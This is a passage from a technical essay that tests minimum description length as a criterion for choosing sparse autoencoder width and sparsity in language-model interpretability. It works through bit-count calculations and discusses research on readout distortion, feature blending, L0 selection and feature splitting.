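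Coding the error would remove the need for a threshold. Activations have no natural precision like the whole numbers of pixels, but if the rounding is fine enough, its step width adds the same number of bits to every dictionary's total and drops out of the comparison. For Gaussian errors with equal variance in all 768 entries, the part that differs between dictionaries is

$$\text{bits for the code} + \frac{768}{2}\log_2(\text{error}) + \text{bits for the dictionary}$$

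Under this formula, going from 65 active latents to 66 in the GPT-2 example adds about 16 bits to the code, so it shortens the whole message only if it reduces the error by at least 2.8%. We can also use the formula to check whether the SAE shortens the message at all. Leaving 7% of the variance in the error saves 1,473 bits compared with sending the activation by itself. The code takes 1,102 bits, which leaves a net saving of about 370 bits per token. The bits needed to send the dictionary offset that saving over the first 830,000 tokens. As in the comparison with dense codes, unequal variances could shrink the saving or eliminate it.

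These are calculations, and nobody appears to have selected an SAE this way. The rule also has a drawback for interpretability, because it requires encoding all of the error, including variation that the language model never uses.

### What the error should measure

A tolerance on the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ has the same drawback, since all directions count equally. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a tolerance on the rise in the language model's cross-entropy loss, which avoids this. Measured in bits, the rise is a code length, the number of extra bits per token needed to compress the text using the model's predictions when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. But these bits encode text, so adding them to the bits of the code for $x$ would require deciding how much weight to give each.

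Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, considers a third measure. Researchers often fit a linear readout to activations, for example to detect whether a text is in French. Deshpande asks whether a readout fitted afresh to the reconstructions would make the same predictions as one fitted to the original activations. For a batch of activations $X$, a matrix $K_X$ turns any list of target values $y$ into the predictions of the best regularised linear readout. The distortion for that target is

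$$\lVert K_X\,y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\rVert^2$$

Two reconstructions can have equal error and equal L0 but differ in this distortion. Deshpande proves this with two-dimensional examples in which both reconstructions have the same total error and one active latent per input, but each alters a different coordinate. Only one of them therefore degrades a readout of the first coordinate.

The two measures also weigh directions differently. If the reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, dropping one increases squared error by its full variance. The increase in average distortion over all possible readouts levels off as that variance grows, because a direction that is already easy to read cannot become much easier. Under both measures, the best reconstruction still keeps the directions with the most variance, unless the experimenter gives certain readouts more weight.

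Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small activations after the eighth block, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. One SAE in each pair minimised squared error, and the other minimised a combination of squared error and readout distortion. The combined objective reduced distortion on held-out activations by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. The SAE trained with it did clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets, and the ordinary SAE did clearly better on 9% to 10%.

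For these pairs, the simple bound gives almost the same description length for either SAE, about 650 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Their reconstruction errors also match, so a criterion based only on these two numbers can hardly distinguish them. The entropies of their codes might differ, but Deshpande did not estimate description lengths and leaves to future work a measurement that includes the support, the strengths and the dictionary.

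Preserving readouts had mixed effects on other measures. When Deshpande put the reconstructions into GPT-2, the new SAEs changed its predictions on ordinary text by 1% to 3% less than the ordinary SAEs did. On prompts that require choosing which of two names completes a sentence, they lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points more than the ordinary SAEs did. In a single pair of SAEs for another model, Pythia-160M, preserving readouts also made labelled concepts slightly harder to detect from five latents. The choice of dictionary could therefore depend on whether the tolerance applies to readouts, average predictions or a specific task. The main result covers only one layer of a small model.

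Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, turn the question around and start from what the receiver will want to know. An encoder sends a few bits about an input. Only then does the receiver learn which yes-or-no question to answer, out of a known family of questions, and the error rate must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every one of them. They prove that a number of bits proportional to

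$$d^*\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

is always enough. Here $d^*$, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of questions in the family whose answers can occur in every combination. A family may contain millions of questions and still have a small $d^*$ if the answers to a few of them largely determine the rest.

To see whether SAEs come near such lengths, Hu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, for reconstruction only. They count the bits as the logarithm of the number of possible codes. With $W$ latents, at most $k$ active and strengths rounded to $2^q$ levels including zero, this gives

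$$B = \left\lceil \log_2 \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{W}{i}(2^q-1)^i \right\rceil$$

This is the earlier count for an unordered set with the number of active latents included, and it again gives about 1,100 bits for the GPT-2 example.

In one experiment, each input was a noisy version of one of at most 64 prototypes, and the questions were about which prototype it was. For each permitted error rate, Hu and colleagues looked for the shortest code among 36 SAE configurations. In 15 of the 18 cases with results at several error limits, tightening the limit raised the median code length by two bits or less. The median was typically one to three bits more than the number needed to name the prototype. But in 91 other runs, no configuration met the limit.

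In another experiment, each input was up to ten independent numbers between 1 and 1,024, and each question was whether a certain number was below a certain threshold. The error now fell roughly exponentially as the bits per number increased. For comparison, dividing each number's range into equal intervals halves the worst error with every extra bit.

The strictness of the tolerance therefore matters much more for continuous data than for discrete data. A code that identifies one of a few discrete possibilities is enough to answer every question, while more bits always make the description of a continuous quantity more accurate. Language-model activations may well contain both kinds of information. Hu and colleagues also let the receiver of the discrete codes use a lookup table for every question, so a short code in that experiment need not consist of latents that people can understand one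 at a time. They point out that short codes do not guarantee simple linear readouts.

### Short codes and the network's computation

All these measures assume that a good description of the activations helps to explain the network. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this in a January 2025 post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish "features of the activations", which explain the statistical structure of the activations, from "features of the model", which are the units that the network's computations use. The post suggests finding the first kind by minimising the number of bits needed to describe the activations, which is the criterion discussed here. It suggests looking for the second kind by making the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible.

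The shortest description of a network's activations can include structure that the network doesn't use in its computation, because activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. The shortest description of its activations would use the curve, although the curve plays no part in what the network computes.

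Another example in the post concerns blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use the colour and the shape separately, but an SAE with four latents will learn one latent for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. According to the post, this dictionary also has the shorter description length.

That last claim depends on the code. If all four objects are equally common and each latent is coded separately, describing an object takes 3.2 bits with the combinations and 4 bits with the four separate properties. But a sender who knows that every object has exactly one colour and one shape needs 2 bits with either dictionary.

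Counting the bits needed for the dictionary can also reverse the order. With 32 colours and 32 shapes, coding each direction separately takes 11.4 bits per token for the 1,024 combinations and 12.8 bits for the 64 properties. But the dictionary of combinations has 960 more directions, which take 11.8 million bits at GPT-2's size. By this calculation, the complete message is shorter with separate properties up to about 8 million tokens and shorter with combinations beyond that. The network reads colour and shape separately however many tokens we encode, so this example supports the objection more strongly than the original one.

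Measuring the error by the model's loss answers part of the objection. It allows a code to drop information that the network doesn't use, such as the position on the curve. It doesn't help with colours and shapes, where both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly and leave the loss unchanged.

One reader of the post proposed changing a latent's value and checking whether the model's output changes as expected, which can expose latents that the network doesn't use. Another argued that learning that a model represents red squares is valuable even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately, since one can work out the effect of "red" from the latents for red squares and red circles. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information. They saw working out the model's units from its later computations as the main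 task of a decomposition, so they thought a method that leaves this for afterwards fails at that task. They agreed that their argument was not conclusive, and noted that SAEs do not always learn combinations. With three colours and three shapes present at once, for example, nine combinations would be active but only six properties.

Some researchers have responded by applying description length to the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. Training favours simple components, which each involve few directions and few layers, and favours using as few of them as possible on any one input. For each input, the method estimates how much each component influences the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains them to reproduce the output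 on their own.

Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks up to a small error, but described scaling to larger networks as an open challenge. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the requirements that the components add up to the network and that few are active at once.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to language models, using minimum description length to decide which small pieces of different weight matrices belong together. With $k$ groups, naming an active group takes $\log_2 k$ bits, just as naming an active latent takes $\log_2 D$. The paper's reason for counting these bits is that people can more easily combine their explanations of different inputs if the same groups are active on them. This, too, is an assumption about what people find easy to understand.

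## Which width and sparsity the criterion prefers

An SAE with a wider dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, which saves bits, but identifying each active latent takes more bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey expected the code to be shortest where the two effects balance. How far a dictionary can widen before they balance depends on how quickly the number of active latents (L0) falls.

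### When doubling the width pays

Since doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, a dictionary twice as wide that reaches the same error with $L_0'$ active latents instead of $L_0$ has the shorter code when

$$L_0'\,(B+\log_2 D+1) < L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

L0 must therefore fall by more than a fraction $1/(B+\log_2 D+1)$. For the GPT-2 example, this is 4.4%, or about three of the 65 active latents.

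The threshold is higher if the sender leaves out the order of the latents. Doubling the width still adds about 65 bits, but dropping one active latent now saves 16.6 bits instead of 22.6, so L0 has to fall by about 6%, or four latents, to offset the increase. Rounding the strengths to 5 bits raises the threshold to almost 7%, because each dropped latent then saves less.

These thresholds are low, and they fall as the dictionary grows. By the simple bound, doubling the width shortens the description if L0 falls by 5.6% at a width of 1,000, but by only 3.1% at 16 million. In the GPT-2 example, halving L0 would offset a 3.2-million-fold increase in width under the same bound. Leaving out the order of the active latents lowers that limit, but it is still more than 1.6 billion latents.

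The same reasoning applies to adding one latent. Suppose the sender codes each latent separately and the new latent fires on one token in 100,000. Each firing takes about 25 bits to code, including 7 for the strength. Dropping one firing of an average latent in the GPT-2 example saves about 15.5 bits, so the new latent shortens the code if it replaces two average latents whenever it fires. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has to replace only three.

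All these figures are calculated from the bit count and leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Those bits grow in proportion to the dictionary's width, while the bits needed to name a latent grow only with the logarithm of the width. For very wide dictionaries, sending the dictionary therefore limits the width more than naming the latents does.

### Data with a known number of parts

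The bits needed to identify the active latents do little to limit the dictionary's width, as an example with a known answer shows. Suppose each input contains any four of 64 concepts, and each concept is either on or off. A dictionary could have one latent per concept, one per pair of concepts or one per set of four.

| Dictionary | Width | Active latents | Bits, ordered list | Bits, unordered set |
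|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 64 | 4 | 24.0 | 19.3 |
| Pairs | 2,016 | 2 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Sets of four | 635,376 | 1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

The simple bound favours the widest dictionary, which is a lookup table. Leaving out the order of the active directions removes this bias, but the table then ties with the dictionary of single concepts. The dictionary term breaks the tie in favour of the single concepts, which take about 33,000 bits to send if each direction has 32 entries at 16 bits, compared with about 325 million for the table.

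Concepts that vary in strength would also count against the table. A latent that represents four concepts has only one strength, so it can't reproduce four strengths that change independently.

Anthropic's experiment of May 2023 used data of this kind, with strengths that could vary, and its measure of total information included the dictionary. The researchers generated sparse vectors with known numbers of possible and active entries, and projected them randomly into 32 dimensions. They then tried to recover the original structure with a dictionary learning method older than SAEs. This method searches for sparse codes and updates the dictionary to fit them. The researchers varied the dictionary's size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, then plotted error against total information.

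The curves turned at the correct dictionary size, and Anthropic called this turn a "bounce". Dictionaries of that size also matched the true directions best, according to a similarity score that researchers can compute only when they know those directions.

Anthropic hoped to use one measure to settle both how many latents a dictionary should have and what a "feature" is. Its update suggested that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

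### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar bounce in data that nobody had constructed for the purpose. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. The SAEs encoded the images themselves, so the experiment did not involve another network's activations. The procedure had five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
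2. Train a set of SAEs that stay within it.
3. Round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Add up the entropies of the rounded latents.
5. Select the SAE with the smallest total.

The tolerance of 0.0150, which allowed rounding to about 5 bits per strength, applied to test images. An SAE that has memorised its training images may fail to reconstruct new ones.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. A complicated digit can therefore use more latents than a simple one. They usually trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the test error settled, but stopped earlier when an SAE began to overfit.

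They then compared SAEs with the same test error but different widths and L0, and described four points along the resulting curve:

| Point | Width and L0 | What the latents look like |
|---|---|---|
| A | Widest, lowest L0 | Nearly whole digits, similar to images in the dataset |
| B | Shortest description | Longer line segments or strokes that several digits could share |
| C | Narrower, higher L0 | Small sections of digits |
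| D | Narrowest, highest L0 | Dense patterns like those from principal component analysis |

From B towards D, the description length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that most of the bits encoded the strengths of the active latents. From B towards A, L0 continued to fall, but specifying which latents were active took more bits than the lower L0 saved.

With 5 bits per strength and 1,000 latents, the break-even rule based on the simple bound requires L0 to fall by about 6% with each doubling of width. The actual count used entropies, so the exact threshold near A would differ, but the rise in description length there implies that widening had almost stopped reducing L0.

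The small dataset may explain part of this. According to the forum version, the latents at A look noisy because training had to stop early to prevent overfitting. A latent that resembles one training image often fits a new image badly, so the SAE needs more latents to correct the error. With more training images, wide dictionaries might have reached the same test error with fewer active latents, which would move the minimum towards A. Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary would move the minimum away from A.

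Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description length seemed to start rising at about the width where more latents were dead, meaning they never fired. They did not test this systematically and thought it might depend on the dataset. Dead latents cannot cause the rise, because a latent that never fires has zero entropy. Both changes might instead occur at the width where training stops finding useful new directions.

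Even if the two points coincide, the number of dead latents would be an unreliable guide to the best width, because it also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. With a different initialisation and an additional training loss, only 7% were dead, even in their SAE with 16 million latents.

The strokes at B are a sensible way to break digits into parts, and the criterion selected them without using any definition of a stroke. But this is one experiment on one small image dataset at one tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by looking at a sample that ranged from frequent to rare. They did not ask other people to rate the latents, and they did not measure how well the latents matched strokes.

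The minimum on MNIST is also weaker evidence of "real features" than Anthropic's bounce, because Anthropic could compare its result with the true number of directions, and nobody knows how many strokes MNIST contains. Under the simple bound, a minimum appears whenever the savings from further widening fall below the break-even threshold. Those savings can shrink gradually, so a minimum can appear even in data with no correct number of parts.

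### An illustration for language models

Ayonrinde and colleagues did not trace such a curve for a language model, but they suggested studying the best width and sparsity at a given error through scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a network's performance from quantities such as its size, like the one Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs. With $k$ active latents, their equation predicts a normalised error of

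$$e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln D-0.042\,\ln k\,\ln D}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

Widening the dictionary reduces only the first term, because the second is the error that remains at any width. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other components, including unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an SAE to model.

For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 128 active, the equation gives an error of 0.393. The following table holds this error constant and solves for the number of active latents at other widths, with 7 bits per strength:

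| Width | Active latents | Bits, ordered list | Bits, unordered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 262 | 5,502 | 3,767 |
| 32,768 | 128 | 2,816 | 2,100 |
| 65,536 | 74 | 1,702 | 1,345 |
| 131,072 | 48 | 1,152 | 949 |
| 262,144 | 33 | 825 | 702 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width reduces L0 by at least 30%, and a reduction of 4% to 8% would be enough to shorten the code. The widest dictionary in the table therefore has the shortest description length as well as the lowest L0. Gao and colleagues rounded the coefficients in their equation, but the margin is too large for rounding to reverse the result.

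The same holds at a stricter tolerance. At an error of 0.3, widening the dictionary from about 138,000 latents to 415,000 lowers L0 from 256 to 128 and cuts the simple bound from about 6,160 bits to 3,285. But a strict tolerance limits how sparse the code can get. At an error of 0.2, the second term alone is too large with fewer than about 30 active latents, however wide the dictionary is.

If we extrapolate the equation far beyond the SAEs it was fitted to, the simple bound at an error of 0.393 does reach a minimum, at about two active latents and three quadrillion latents in total. We shouldn't take this prediction literally, but it shows how weakly a logarithmic penalty limits the width.

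The best width is much smaller when the total includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. The size of GPT-4's activations is not public, so suppose each direction has 10,000 entries at 16 bits each. Suppose also that the sender encodes 40 billion tokens, the number Gao and colleagues used to train their largest SAE. The combined length of the code and dictionary is then shortest at roughly 8 to 17 million latents, with about 10 active. More tokens would increase the best width. This estimate is still an extrapolation, since the plotted curves start at 32 active latents.

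These illustrative figures are predicted errors for SAEs from 2024, at one layer of one model. The table's tolerance is also loose, since an error of 0.393 leaves almost 40% of the variance unexplained. A measured curve could bend earlier, for instance if training used the additional latents poorly or the scaling law broke down at larger widths.

The result differs from the one on MNIST, where the description length started to rise even without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary. One likely reason is the amount of data. With billions of tokens, a dictionary can include many more specific latents that are still useful on new text, while with 60,000 images it soon overfits.

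Anthropic tried an information measure on a real language model a few months after its synthetic experiment. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion 512-dimensional activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. They had hoped that the best factorization would be the one that minimised the total information of the autoencoder and the data.

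That total did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed to Bricken and colleagues. Some SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low error had a smaller total than sparser SAEs with higher error. Bricken and colleagues gave up on finding a single score and relied on inspecting latents, how many latents fired and how often, reconstruction error, and toy models.

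This counts against the broad idea that less information means better latents, but it doesn't directly test that idea at equal error. When the total description length includes the error, a denser code can shorten the total by reducing the error. For Gaussian errors in 512 dimensions, halving the squared error saves 256 bits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, that is enough to send about 13 more active latents at 19 bits each.

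An increase from tens of active latents to hundreds would need a much larger improvement, so the way of measuring information may also have contributed. If Bricken and colleagues used the 100-bin histogram from May, the weakest activations shared a bin with zero and added almost nothing to the total. An SAE with many weak activations would then have seemed to need fewer bits to describe than its L0 suggests.

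### Finding L0 from the dictionary itself

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that the data contain a certain number of concepts per input and ask what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from that number.

Their simplest example of the blending that occurs when L0 is too low is an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. Concept 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both concepts occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%.

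With one latent per concept, the SAE reconstructs concept 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both concepts occur, it misses one completely, which gives an error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes concepts 1 and 2 in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises to 0.308 when concept 1 occurs alone but falls to 0.077 when both occur, and the average falls to 0.154. Because concept 2 never occurs alone in this example, an even better solution is one latent for concept 1 and another for the sum of both, which would reconstruct everything exactly.

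Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for perpendicular concepts. Suppose some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE can represent at once. Tilting an active latent slightly towards an excluded concept reduces the error on these inputs in proportion to the tilt, but increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

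They confirmed this in a toy problem with five concepts, with an average of two present per input. One concept was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but one with an L0 of 1.8 moved away from the correct dictionary even though it started there, mixing some of the correlated concept into the other four latents. When the correlation was negative, those latents took on a negative amount of that concept. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

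The experiments and the proof don't match completely. In the proof, mixing helps whenever concepts occur together, but uncorrelated concepts did not mix in the toy problem. The proof also cannot explain negative components, because all strengths in it are positive. These mismatches may arise because the proof leaves out the SAE's offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so presumably the latents can make use of only departures from that average.

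In the larger toy problem with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, setting L0 to 5 damaged every latent. Setting it to 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. An SAE that began training with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct concepts, while one that began at 2 never fully recovered.

To detect such mixing without knowing the concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another:

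$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain a bit of the same concept, their directions overlap and the average rises. In the toy problem, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the 50 concepts had only 40 dimensions, which forced the true directions to overlap as well.

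They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near this point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a labelled property. Most open-source SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, which they consider too sparse.

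Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 labelled properties, and the predictions first improved and then worsened as they allowed more active latents.

The diagnostic is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best value. For one layer of Gemma, the curve is almost flat over a long range that includes its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the bend just before the sharp rise, and recommend also using probing tasks where labels exist.

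There may not be a single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed to mix more concepts. The best L0 also depends on the type of SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300.

### Whether description length picks the same L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that minimum description length cannot be used to choose L0 for a given width, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal errors. At a fixed width, SAEs with different L0 normally have different errors, so they can't be compared. The formal definition by Ayonrinde and colleagues can still be applied, since it requires only that the error stay below the tolerance. But adding active latents at a fixed width normally lengthens the code, so the criterion selects the sparsest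 SAE that meets the tolerance, and the choice of tolerance effectively determines L0.

With a loose tolerance, the criterion can select the wrong dictionary. In the toy problem with 50 concepts, the blended SAE had an L0 of 5 and an error of 2.73. If all latents fire equally often and each strength takes 5 bits, the blended SAE's code takes about 48 bits, compared with 93 for the correct dictionary at its true L0 of 11. With any tolerance above 2.73, the criterion would therefore favour the blended SAE over the correct dictionary. Comparing both at an L0 of 5 doesn't help, because their codes then take about the same number of bits and the correct dictionary has the larger error.

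A strict tolerance would rule out the blended SAE, and so would coding the error. The toy data occupy 50 dimensions, so if the correct dictionary reduced the error to a hundredth of 2.73, it would save about 166 bits on the error under the Gaussian formula, more than the 45 bits it adds to the code. The criterion can recover the true L0 here because the data contain only the 50 concepts, so the correct dictionary leaves almost no error.

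When an SAE reconstructs a language model's activations, an unknown part of the error is presumably noise or structure that the SAE cannot represent, so there is no obvious error tolerance that would separate a correct dictionary from a blended one. For the Gemma and Llama SAEs with 32,768 latents, a code with an L0 of 200 takes about 3,150 bits when the active latents are encoded as an unordered set, while one with an L0 of 100 takes 1,675. Description length would therefore select the denser code only if the sparser code's error exceeded the tolerance.

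One could set the error tolerance by using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to find the best L0 for one width and measuring the error there, but the two methods imply opposite changes in L0 as the dictionary grows. At equal error, a wider dictionary normally uses fewer active latents. In the toy problem, however, the correct L0 rose from 7.6 for an SAE with 25 latents, which can represent only half of the concepts, to 11 for one with 50. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect wider SAEs in general to need a higher L0, because they can represent more of the concepts present on each input. If that also holds in language models, widening a dictionary at constant error would take its L0 further below the correct value, and the shorter codes would come partly from blending concepts.

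## Separate coding and feature splitting

A wider dictionary can represent concepts that a smaller one lacks, but it can also use its extra latents for combinations of concepts it already has, which lowers L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that counting bits can limit such combinations. Their argument depends on coding every latent separately, which they justify with a requirement they call independent additivity.

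### The case for coding latents one at a time

A set of latents is independently additive if people can understand each latent by itself and then add up the explanations. If $z_i$ is the part of the code $z$ that belongs to latent $i$, and $e$ stands for the explanation, this means

$$e(z)\approx\sum_i e(z_i)$$

For vectors, the sum is ordinary addition. For verbal explanations it usually means putting words together, as in "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball". The reasoning that leads from here to the bit count has four steps:

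1. People interpret latents one at a time.
2. There are too many combinations of latents to inspect.
3. The explanation of a code must therefore be the sum of the explanations of its latents.
4. The description length must then be a sum too, with each latent coded by itself.

Researchers mostly read latents one at a time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, notes that most evaluations start by producing a one-sentence explanation for each latent. An early post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, adds such explanations together in a real example. On the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", two latents fire strongly, one for the letter "w" (strength 4) and one for "Let" followed by a letter (strength 7). The post reads the activation as the sum of the two. These examples only show how researchers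 read codes, and such a reading could still miss something.

There are too many combinations of latents for a reader to check. The 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 example form 312 million pairs, which would take ten years to check at one second per pair, and there are about $10^{195}$ possible sets of 65. But a reader needs to know only about the combinations that mean something different from the sum of their parts. If there are few of these, a list of exceptions would cover them. The count therefore rules out arbitrary interactions between latents, but not all interactions. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves allow latents that can fire only when a more general "parent" latent fires.

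### Adding vectors and adding meanings

According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, a linear decoder satisfies independent additivity immediately. This holds for vectors, because each active latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Whether the latents' meanings also add depends on how the network represents them.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck, so the network needs something besides the sum to tell the two scenes apart.

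A network could multiply the vector for the lower animal by a fixed matrix $A$ before adding it, which gives $x + Ay$. In an idealised case, an SAE trained on such sums would find two directions for every concept, such as "duck on top" and "duck underneath". Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. The meanings now add up again, but the dictionary is twice as wide. By the simple bound, doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, which specifies whether the animal is on top or underneath. Two latents that seem to stand for the same concept may therefore carry different information. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks work this way.

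Other ways of representing relations fit the requirement less well. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that some language models link two tokens by giving them similar vectors in a small subspace, much as two database entries can share an ID number. Such a vector may mean only that it matches another one, so it could not be fully explained by itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a small transformer that represents the order of two items through relative strengths, with no separate direction for order. The SAEs trained on it learned some latents whose strengths correspond to different orders. A reader can still interpret such a latent alone, but has to check its strength as well as whether it is on.

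Additive explanations are also supposed to help with interventions, because the effect of changing a latent should be predictable from its explanation. Wattenberg and Viégas show how duplicates could interfere with this. Suppose each token's activation contains its own toxicity in one direction and the previous token's toxicity in another. A detector might work well using only the second direction, but reducing the toxicity of the output might require changing both by different amounts. The effects of changing two latents also need not add up, because the later layers of the network are nonlinear even if the decoder is linear.

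### Separate lengths and total correlation

Code lengths don't have to add up even if explanations do. A sender who knows that two latents tend to fire together can send a shorter message, and the receiver will still recover the same latents with the same meanings. Independent additivity therefore restricts the decoder more clearly than it restricts the code. The sum of separate lengths makes more sense as a rough measure of how much someone has to take in if they read every latent without looking at the others.

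Information theory has a name for the difference between the two lengths. For latents $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, the total correlation is

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(Y_i)-H(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$$

where the last term is the entropy of the whole code. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, describe it as the cost of coding the components as if they were independent, compared with the true entropy. It is zero only if they really are independent. Separate coding therefore overcounts whenever latents fire together more often than chance, and also when they do so less often than chance.

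The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed minimising the same sum of entropies in 1989. As Painsky and colleagues explain, he wanted a recoding that loses no information and whose components are as independent as possible. Such a recoding leaves the entropy of the whole fixed, so only the overcount can change. When two SAEs encode exactly the same information, the description-length criterion likewise prefers the one whose latents are more nearly independent. This preference is reasonable if the underlying concepts are independent, but many concepts in text are not.

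### Useful and useless splitting

In the forum version of their proposal, Ayonrinde and colleagues call feature splitting desirable when a new latent stands for a natural concept that the dictionary had not represented well. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one latent for mathematical terminology, while larger ones distinguished quantifiers from category theory. Splitting is undesirable when the new latent only recombines existing directions to lower L0. The standard example also comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

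Many cases fall in between. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the same dictionary has no general latent for English prepositions but has one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into latents for digits, letters and encoded ordinary text. The paper argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchical concepts, so such a split doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept.

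Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measure part of the distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which shares two authors with the description-length proposal. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE had missed, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Because testing every combination would take too long, they sort latents by how closely their directions match those in the smaller SAE.

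Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE for GPT-2, 657 were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a lower figure, with a third of the latents representing new concepts when the dictionary doubles in size.

Some reconstruction latents are useful, though. When Leask and colleagues swapped them in for the matching latents of the smaller SAE, both L0 and the error fell on average. Latents with similar directions can also have different meanings. For example, latents for commas and question marks could both lie close to a general punctuation latent and still reflect a distinction that the network uses.

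Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time.

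The parts explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the combined latents may also contain something the parts don't capture. For example, a network might store facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist. A latent isn't redundant just because the meta-SAE finds parts in it. Shi and colleagues call for causal tests of whether split latents have distinct roles, which would address more directly whether the latents are useful.

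### Two concepts and a possible third latent

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate useless splitting with two concepts, A and B, each either on or off. An activation is zero, $v_A$, $v_B$ or $v_A+v_B$. An SAE can represent all four with one latent for A and one for B. It can also learn a third latent with the direction $v_A+v_B$ for inputs that contain both, and use the first two only when A or B occurs alone. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly.

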